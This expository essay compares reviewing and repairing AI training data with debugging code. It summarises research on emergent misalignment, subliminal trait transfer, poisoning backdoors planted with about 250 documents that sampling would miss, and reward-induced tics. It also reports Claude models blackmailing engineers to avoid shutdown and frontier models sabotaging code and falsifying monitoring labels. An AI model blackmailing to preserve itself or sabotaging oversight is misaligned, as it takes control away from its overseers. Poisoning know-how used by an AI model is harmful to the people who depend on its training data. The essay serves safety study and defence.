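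To test the first account, Nadaf looked for a representation of the author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious, so any difference in the network's internal activity came from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and extracted the four main directions of difference in each. The directions overlapped by 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random directions, so the model represented recklessness in much the same way whatever the subject.

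Nadaf then removed these directions from the network's activity throughout a harmful fine-tune. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence for the first account, though removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment didn't separate the narrow lesson from the broad one. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more broad misalignment than combining the separate effects would explain. That makes sense if the examples act as evidence about an author, since someone who gives reckless advice on four subjects is more clearly reckless than someone who does so on only one.

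Nadaf's attempt to reproduce the original contrast gave a different result. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version. This is one researcher's work on one model, but it suggests that readers can't assume the educational framing makes such data safe in every model.

### The same data in different models

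A reader of the data also needs to know which weights training starts from. The one-weight program hides this, because it reaches θ = 2 from any starting point. With two weights it no longer does. Take the program

y = ax + bx²

and the example (2, 4). Any weights with 2a + 4b = 4 fit this example perfectly. If training starts from a = 0 and b = 0, with a small enough learning rate, every step moves the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2, and they settle at a = 0.4 and b = 0.8. If training starts from a = 2 and b = 0, the program already fits and nothing changes. Given the input 5, the first program returns 22 and the second returns 10. The two runs used the same data, structure and learning rate.

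Domingues and colleagues provide the nearest thing to this comparison for language models. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, if r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, because the rate covered half the distance to 100%. The average shift across the behaviours and the 13 datasets didn't follow model size. It was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

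The extreme results call for some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. The fine-tuning method changed the attention weights in only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, because the other layers use a different mechanism, and this may be why the data had so little effect. Each combination was also run with only one seed. But even closely related models differed. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B had almost the same average shift (0.220 and 0.217), yet the larger model became noticeably more sycophantic (0.116) and the smaller one hardly did (0.005).

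The original insecure code caused no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, on average across these eight models, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the broader test. A reviewer who expected the code to make these models praise violence, as it had in the GPT-4o experiment, would have been wrong. A tester who asked only the usual questions would have concluded that the data was harmless.

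### A preference carried by numbers

A person can at least see that insecure code is insecure. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which the text gives a reader nothing to notice, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats and to think about them all the time. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
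2. Software discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student model, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, trains on the remaining numbers. It never sees the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect also occurs with other animals. This matters in practice because developers often fine-tune models on text written by other models, and a teacher's faults might pass to the student in the same way.

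Cloud and colleagues proposed a mathematical reason why the student should start from the same weights as the teacher. For a network with one output and squared error, the argument is short. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, which is now a list with one number for each weight. On any input, their outputs differ by about g·Δ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by η(g·Δ)g, where η (eta) is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

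η(g·Δ)g · Δ = η(g·Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its gradient differs from the teacher's, so the expression is no longer a square and can have either sign.

In the cat experiment, the teacher differs from the student in its instruction, not its weights, so this argument doesn't apply directly. To explain this case, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that such an instruction acts much like a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar list of its own.

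Later experiments show that sharing a base model helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose starting weights and pretraining data they could vary separately. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every student in a control group, whose numbers came from a teacher with no preference. These are their results for Pythia, the family of models used in the seed experiments above:

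| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures. Most of the strongest of these results came after long training that made the students somewhat worse at predicting text, so the risk in ordinary use may be lower.

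Tang and colleagues also tested checkpoints from a single pretraining run. When trained on the same numbers from a teacher at step 85,000, students from later steps acquired a stronger preference than a student from step 85,000 did.

In the Pythia models, the frequencies of the numbers carried part of the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's responses, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another model family. Earlier work on larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers between responses removed most of the effect, which suggests that their order mattered. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that the teacher behaves almost like a random network when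 it turns a preference into numbers. If so, the link between a number and an animal exists only in a particular set of weights. A reviewer could therefore see from a histogram that something had shifted the numbers, but not that the cause was a preference for cats.

Even knowing the teacher's preference isn't always enough to predict the student's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so the student of a teacher that prefers emerald might prefer another colour.

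The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is the table of weights in one layer, the adapted layer uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow tables, r (the rank) is their shorter side, and α is a scaling constant. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 numbers to train, compared with 17 million in the layer itself. The preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, while the preference for eagles needed rank 64. With very high ranks, or when they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so calling the phenomenon an artefact of LoRA seems too strong.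 Still, a reviewer would need to know the rank of the adapter as well as the data. The seed that the teacher used to generate its numbers mattered too, much more than the seed used to train the student. Two datasets from the same teacher, with nothing to distinguish them for a reader, can have quite different effects.

### Hidden documents in a large corpus

Nobody can read an entire pretraining corpus, so reviewers have to sample it. Sampling works for properties spread across many documents, such as the proportion of spam, but it fails if a small number of documents can plant a behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that they can. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

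The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, using larger corpora for larger models. They tried to plant a simple back door that makes the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The back door worked at every size with 250 planted documents, but didn't work reliably at any size with 100. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to attack. For the 13-billion-weight model, Anthropic puts the 250 documents at 0.00016% of the training tokens.

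If a fraction p of the documents are malicious and a reviewer reads n documents at random, the chance of seeing at least one malicious document is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The largest corpus in the study had 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that makes 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is malicious. A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents has about a 1% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read 3.1 million documents. At a minute each, that would take about 26 years of full-time work. If the result also held for a pool like the 9.7 billion web documents left after Olmo 3's engineers removed duplicates, the reviewer would need to read about 116 million for the same 95% chance.

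Conventional source code has the same weakness, since one malicious line in a million can open a back door and a random sample of lines would almost certainly miss it. Programmers therefore review every change before accepting it, and compilers reject invalid code. Web pages enter a corpus by the billion with no comparable check. Automatic filters scan every document, which is better than sampling, but someone has to decide what they should look for.

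Anthropic notes that nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code on cue, which earlier studies found harder to plant. Anthropic also thinks defenders have an advantage, because attackers must commit to their documents before defenders examine the corpus and the trained model.

### Reviewing data with the model's help

A reader can't see what a training step will do to a particular set of weights, but a developer who has the weights can calculate it. Nadaf did this for the first step of fine-tuning. For each of a set of test questions, Nadaf took one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. The margin M is the log-probability that the model gives the misaligned answer, minus the log-probability that it gives the aligned one. With the usual optimiser, the first step moves every weight by the same amount,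 up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Calling that step u, the predicted effect on the margin is

R = ∇M · u, with u = −sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the fine-tuning data. Suppose a model has two weights, ∇L is (3, −0.5) and ∇M is (−0.2, 0.1). Then u is (−1, 1) and R is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the first step will make the misaligned answer relatively more likely.

On the real model, R was higher for insecure code than for the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of questions, so the calculation detected the change of framing. The difference was small, about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. R also predicted fairly well how far each group's margin would move over the next 375 steps, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.80.

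R would have failed as a way to screen datasets, though, because ordinary harmless conversations scored higher than insecure code. R mainly identifies which questions are easy to shift, and using it to compare datasets makes sense only when the datasets are nearly identical.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted which test questions a model would answer harmfully after narrow fine-tuning. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read each question before the fine-tuning, and fitted a statistical model to predict from this activity how harmless the later answers would be. The predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation between questions. However, fitting the statistical model required scores from models that had already gone through the harmful training, so the method could help a developer choose what to test after fine-tuning, but it can't replace the fine-tuning. They also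 cite Minegishi and colleagues, whose work comes closer to screening the data itself. That group compared training examples, including their answers, with a direction in the network's activity linked to harmful output, and found that the two share a geometry that pushes the model's answers towards harm.

For subliminal learning, models can recover information that no reader could. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites earlier researchers who identified a teacher's hidden trait from the training data alone, by using software to search for a prompt that revealed it. The paper's own method identifies the trait by comparing the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights with directions that represent particular words in the base model. This method doesn't need the data, but it needs a student that has already been fine-tuned. The search for web documents that influence persona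 features, described in the previous section, also requires access to the model.

A developer can use a model to partly review a dataset when reading it fails, but needs the right starting weights and some idea of which trait to look for. For a small dataset, the simplest way to do this is a trial run, in which the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model and tests it. This is closer to testing a program than to reading its source, and the tests can miss things. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping Qwen's default instruction in every example. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instruction. Without any instruction, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original rate they report of 8.9%, so a tester who left out that one sentence would have seen little sign of the preference.

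Trial runs help even less with rare documents in a large corpus. Suppose the developers of the 13-billion-weight model had first trained a 600-million-weight model on a random sample of the same corpus, at the usual 20 tokens per weight. The sample would have held about 12 of the 250 malicious documents, and even 100 were too few to plant the back door reliably. The trial model would very probably have passed every test, including one that used the trigger phrase.

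## Fixing faults by changing the data

Programmers expect to miss some faults when they review code, and they rely on repairing them later. To repair a fault, they reproduce it, find its cause, change the code and recompile it. Then they rerun the program's tests to look for regressions, things that worked before the change and no longer do. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described repairing a model in much this way.

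### OpenAI's goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked the team to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

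The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found a setting where it could reproduce it. ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed it to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine attempts that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the attempts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it gave higher scores to the attempts with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The fault therefore began in a scoring rule rather than in collected text, which is possible because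 reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet the habit also appeared without the instruction. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. The reward makes goblins more common in the model's attempts, developers reuse some of those attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

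OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Removing the reward alone would not have been enough, because by then the fault was also in the training data, as if a faulty program had copied its bug into the source code of the next version.

OpenAI found the cause after GPT-5.5 had started training, so the repair came too late for that model. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. The habit remained in the model's weights, but OpenAI added a plain-English instruction to its prompt in Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who like them.

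The evidence about the cause is good but incomplete. OpenAI doesn't report training two models that differed only in the reward, and it gives no figures for a model trained on the corrected data. The drop in goblins after March came from retiring the personality, which shows that the instruction triggered them but doesn't show that the reward had trained the model to produce them.

### Retraining on corrected preferences

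In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) carried out all the steps, including retraining, on a fault that nobody had planted. They studied OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and saved weights for each training stage. The 7-billion-weight model refused harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning. After preference tuning, it sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 such prompts, 7.63% of its responses were harmful. Safety tests usually present harmful requests on their own, so they would have missed this fault.

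The preference data consisted of 378,341 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected response. To rank these pairs, the researchers first measured a direction for the fault. They ran harmful responses and refusals through the model as it was before preference tuning, averaged its internal activity over each response, and subtracted one average from the other. They then calculated a similar difference for every training pair, accepted minus rejected. If v is the direction for the fault and d is the direction for a pair, the pair's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

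score = (v · d) / (|v| |d|)

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model towards the fault, and a score near −1 means it pushes the model away. This method is much simpler than the influence estimates described earlier. It took about 12 hours on one high-end GPU and cost $30, while a gradient-based method would have taken 128 hours.

Many of the top pairs were mistakes that a person could recognise. The request was harmful, but the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. The developers had used a language model to grade responses from 20 others, and it had sometimes given higher grades to compliance. The researchers tried removing the top pairs and, separately, swapping the responses in them so that the refusal became the accepted one. For each change, they reran the preference tuning from the start.

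| Change to the data | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pairs with the highest scores | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Remove pairs ranked by a gradient method | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Remove random pairs | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Swap the pairs with the highest scores | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Swap random pairs | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |

The percentages in the table are the shares of responses that were harmful after retraining. At best, removal reduced this rate by 63% and swapping by 78%. But removing random pairs moved the rate by about a percentage point in either direction, so small differences in the table mean little. Swapping 30,000 random pairs reduced the rate by a third, which suggests that part of the benefit of swapping didn't depend on finding the right pairs.

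Xiao and Aranguri also checked for regressions. Removing pairs left scores for mathematics and instruction following about the same. Swapping 30,000 pairs lowered the mathematics score from 72.5 to 68.2 and raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 6.8% to 11.2%.

The largest improvement came from a coarser edit. Some of the 20 source models had supplied far more than their share of the suspicious pairs. The researchers used a variant of their ranking to pick the worst four and removed everything those models had contributed, which lowered the harmful rate to 1.17%. This edit requires a record of which model wrote each response.

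This is probably the closest anyone has come to ordinary debugging with a real language model. But the "bug" was spread over thousands of examples, and deleting 8% of the dataset left more than a third of the bug in place. The study also covers only one behaviour in one family of models.

### Teaching Claude to refuse blackmail

The fault Anthropic found was more serious. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and a fix.

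They considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. Training on other tasks might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations, while the dilemmas involved acting alone with tools such as email. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is what we would expect if safety training had mainly shaped the Claude character. Bad behaviour also became less common during reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the other two explanations.

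The obvious fix was to train the model on cases like the ones it failed. Kutasov and colleagues generated dilemmas similar to those in the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced its average rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to only 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to reflect on its ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The model made the same choices in these transcripts but gave more of its reasons. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

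A reviewer who checked only whether each transcript showed the right decision would have passed both datasets. One instruction, even more confusing to a reader, told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. When the researchers left it in the training examples, before well-behaved responses, the misalignment rate fell further.

Training a model on cases like those in the test carries the same risk as rewriting a function until it passes one failing test. Passing is then weak evidence that the function works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than later models that weren't trained on such dilemmas.

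Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for data that resembled the test less. In their best dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the model doesn't have to act. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the responses was crucial. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

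They also trained base models (models that had only been pretrained) on generated documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then briefly on ordinary conversations. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

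The post cautions that a score of zero on the current tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. In July 2026 Anthropic published four more case studies, in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers.

### Whether stories about evil AI were the cause

Anthropic went further in a post on X, quoted by Futurism, saying it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

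The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* don't test this directly, because they only add data. An added example can correct a fault whatever caused it. In the one-weight program, the examples (2, 4) and (2, 6) gave θ = 2.5. Adding (2, 2) lowers θ to 2, but that doesn't show which of the earlier examples had made it too high. To find out, someone has to remove one and train again.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with much smaller models. They compared four models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they replaced documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as threatening, about 9% of the pretraining text, with other documents from the same corpus. For two others, they kept the original text and added generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved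 either badly or well.

The researchers then asked the models, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. Another 1,503, based on textbooks, had no matching documents.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
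|---|---|---|
| Original text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices by about a third on the matching questions and nearly half on the others. This supports a modest version of Anthropic's claim, that such text contributes to misalignment. But the evil portrayals may not have been responsible, since the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion. Adding more stories about misaligned AI had a small effect on the matching questions and none on the others. The original model's misalignment is also hard to judge, because random guessing would produce misaligned choices 50% of the time.

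Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked on questions the examples didn't cover. Tice and colleagues point out that their good stories often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. The filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of an AI making such a choice.

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a standard prompt about being helpful and harmless, the model trained on stories about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the original text. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the model trained on the original text. It had been less well aligned before post-training, so a developer who judged the edit at that stage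 would have reached the opposite conclusion. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

### Deleting knowledge before training

Deleting data seems to work better when the fault is knowledge the model has learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with little knowledge of biological weapons. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text, and used harmless but related facts as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

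Their filter first searched every document for terms from a blocklist. About 92% of the pretraining documents had too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, which selected the documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, including many harmless ones.

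On a test without multiple-choice answers, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics. Their scores on other subjects didn't fall noticeably. The repair was also far harder to undo than other safeguards when the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that had more limited success. The filter cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

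A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their models answered questions about it well, so giving a model a search tool might undo the repair. They also added false information about the dangerous topics to the training data. This didn't help much and often raised the filtered models' test scores on those topics, possibly because the models still learned from the false documents how such questions tend to work.

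### Why unlearning only approximates retraining

Developers often discover a fault in a model that they can't afford to retrain. Unlearning methods adjust the finished weights to try to remove the effect of some training data. In the notation used earlier, the goal is to get from A(all the data) to A(data without the unwanted examples), the weights that retraining would have produced.

The one-weight program shows why this is difficult. The examples (2, 4) and (2, 6) gave θ = 2.5, and retraining without (2, 6) would give θ = 2. A simple way to unlearn (2, 6) is to reverse the training step, moving the weight in the direction that raises the loss on that example. With a learning rate of 0.1:

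| Step | θ before | Gradient on (2, 6) | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | −2.8 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 2.02 | −3.92 | 1.628 |

After two steps θ is almost exactly right, but the third step takes it well past 2, and later steps are larger still. The right place to stop depends on the other example and can't be found from (2, 6) alone, so practical methods also train on data the model should remember. In a large network, many settings of the weights will do badly on the unwanted text and well on the rest, and most of them are not the weights that retraining would have produced.

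Further training can reveal whether a model lacks knowledge or only has it suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text and preserves it for other text. Without further training, circuit breaking suppressed knowledge about weapons about as well as filtering did. But after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the knowledge quickly returned in the models with circuit breaking and not in the filtered ones. Circuit breaking had apparently left the knowledge in the weights and only blocked access to it.

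The nearest equivalent in conventional programming is patching a binary without the source code. This can work, but the programmer sees only the compiled instructions and may add a jump that skips the faulty routine, leaving it in place.

### Why edits are not local

If a programmer corrects the doubling function, only code that uses it can behave differently, but an edit to training data can change the program's answer to any input. The three points used earlier to explain influence functions, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), give θ ≈ 1.643. Deleting (3, 6) lowers θ to 1, so the program's answer for the input 100 falls from about 164 to 100, even though the deleted point was at input 3.

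Engineers knew about this long before chatbots. *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google, called it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper described systems that combine many input signals, such as those that predict which advertisements people will click. If one signal starts to behave differently, or engineers add or remove one, retraining may change the weights on all the others. Sculley and colleagues concluded that engineers can't improve one part of such a system in isolation.

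In language models, the effect of an edit also depends on the rest of the data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles and then fine-tuned them identically. The models could end up with different values, although only the earlier documents differed.

In practice, changing the data doesn't change everything a model does. When Xiao and Aranguri deleted 30,000 preference pairs, the mathematics scores hardly changed. But they had to run the tests to learn this, because developers have no list of the behaviours that depend on a given training example. Such a list would be hard to write. In subliminal learning, for example, a preference for cats passed from one model to another through sequences of numbers.

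### Building a network with removable parts

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to create the missing boundary. The work comes from the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds small groups of neurons called modules to each layer of a network, one for each kind of knowledge that a developer may want to remove. The output of the enlarged part of a layer is

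h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the main part, which is always on, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

Suppose one module is for virology. When the network trains on a batch of virology text, the main part and the virology module work together to predict the next token. The training step always updates the module, but updates the rest of the network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of what the network learns specifically about virology therefore ends up in the module. On general text, training always updates the main part and sometimes switches on a random module, so that the network learns to work with or without it. After training, a developer can delete the virology module.

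The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored it on each subject against an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means that its loss on the subject equals the ordinary model's loss after 60% of training. Switching off a module lowered the score for its subject about as much as never training on the subject, and general performance hardly changed. Fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed subject brought little of it back, but the same fine-tuning largely reversed an unlearning method tested for comparison.

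One GRAM run with four modules gives 16 combinations, and with filtering each would need its own training run. GRAM did better than filtering even when half of the training data had no subject labels. The average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through, and the whole network learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module already specialises in such text and seems to absorb most of what the model learns from it.

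The method worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, the largest size tested. Removal became relatively more effective as the models grew, though Roland and colleagues note that the larger models still predict the removed subjects better in absolute terms. They haven't tested the method after post-training, which might blur the boundaries. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

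Developers also have to choose the modules before training starts. This is reasonable for virology, a known sensitive subject, but OpenAI would not have anticipated needing a module for goblins. GRAM makes some planned deletions local, but it doesn't help with unexpected faults, which are most of what programmers repair.

### The cost of a rebuild

A programmer who changes one file usually recompiles only that file and the parts that depend on it, often in seconds or minutes, so trying another repair if the first fails costs almost nothing. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end GPUs. At $2.50 an hour, the price that Xiao and Aranguri assume, one attempt costs about $50,000, even for a model far smaller than those companies sell.

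Developers can do something like a partial rebuild, because they save the weights after each stage of training. They can repair fine-tuning data without repeating pretraining. Fixing a fault in the pretraining data takes more computation, since every later stage has to run again too, so developers have a strong reason to make repairs late, wherever the fault began. Anthropic blamed the blackmail partly on pretraining, and its most efficient repair was 3 million tokens of advice. Tice and colleagues added their good stories to one model only in the last 1% of its training before post-training. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such stories throughout.

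Late repairs take little enough compute to try many times, and Kutasov and colleagues say that being able to compare many versions of a dataset was one of the most important parts of their work. They form a hypothesis about the cause of a fault, test it in small experiments, and look for a repair that also works on a test unlike the training data. They apply it to a large run only after these steps, and watch for unexpected changes. Programmers debug in a similar way, except that here most of the testing happens on a different model from the one that needs the repair.

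Cost also limits how well anyone can check for regressions. Compiling the same source twice normally produces programs that behave the same way, so a programmer can attribute any new failure to the edit. Retraining a model on the same data with a different seed changes many of its individual answers, so developers need to train several models on each version of the data to separate the effect of an edit from the effect of the seed. Tice and colleagues could afford to train only one model on each version. Their models trained with added good stories scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability, and the researchers can't tell how much of that loss came from the stories.

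## Establishing what a model was trained on

The most effective repair Xiao and Aranguri found was to delete every response that four models had contributed to a dataset. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI had recorded which model wrote each response. Few AI developers publish such detailed records, though programmers get similar records of their code almost automatically.

Git, the most widely used version-control system, saves each change to a program as a commit, which contains the author's name, the date, a short explanation and a pointer to the previous commit. One command shows who last changed each line of a file. Git also computes an identifier for each commit using a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that changes completely if the data changes at all. The hashed data includes the previous commit's identifier, so altering an old line changes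 every later identifier. The licence is usually in a file next to the code. These records can be wrong, since authors type in their own names and sometimes paste code from elsewhere.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit trail for language models. The developer would record the source, collection method and licence of each part of the corpus, the filtering rules, the version of the corpus used in training, and enough of the settings to repeat the run. The developer would also record who approved the run and who allowed exceptions for particular sources.

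### What developers publish

Published records of training data are far from complete. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases, all of which included the weights, against 24 requirements about pretraining. The average release met 8.9 requirements, and none met more than 18. Thirty-seven gave the total amount of data, but only three gave an adequate breakdown by subject and two by language. Partial answers counted as failures, so the scores understate how much developers publish.

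Documentation doesn't reliably improve with newer models. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same model family, Islam and Zaman counted 28 documentation requirements newly met and 38 no longer met. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed the data sources and the share of training text from each, while its reports on later Llama models gave at most broad categories.

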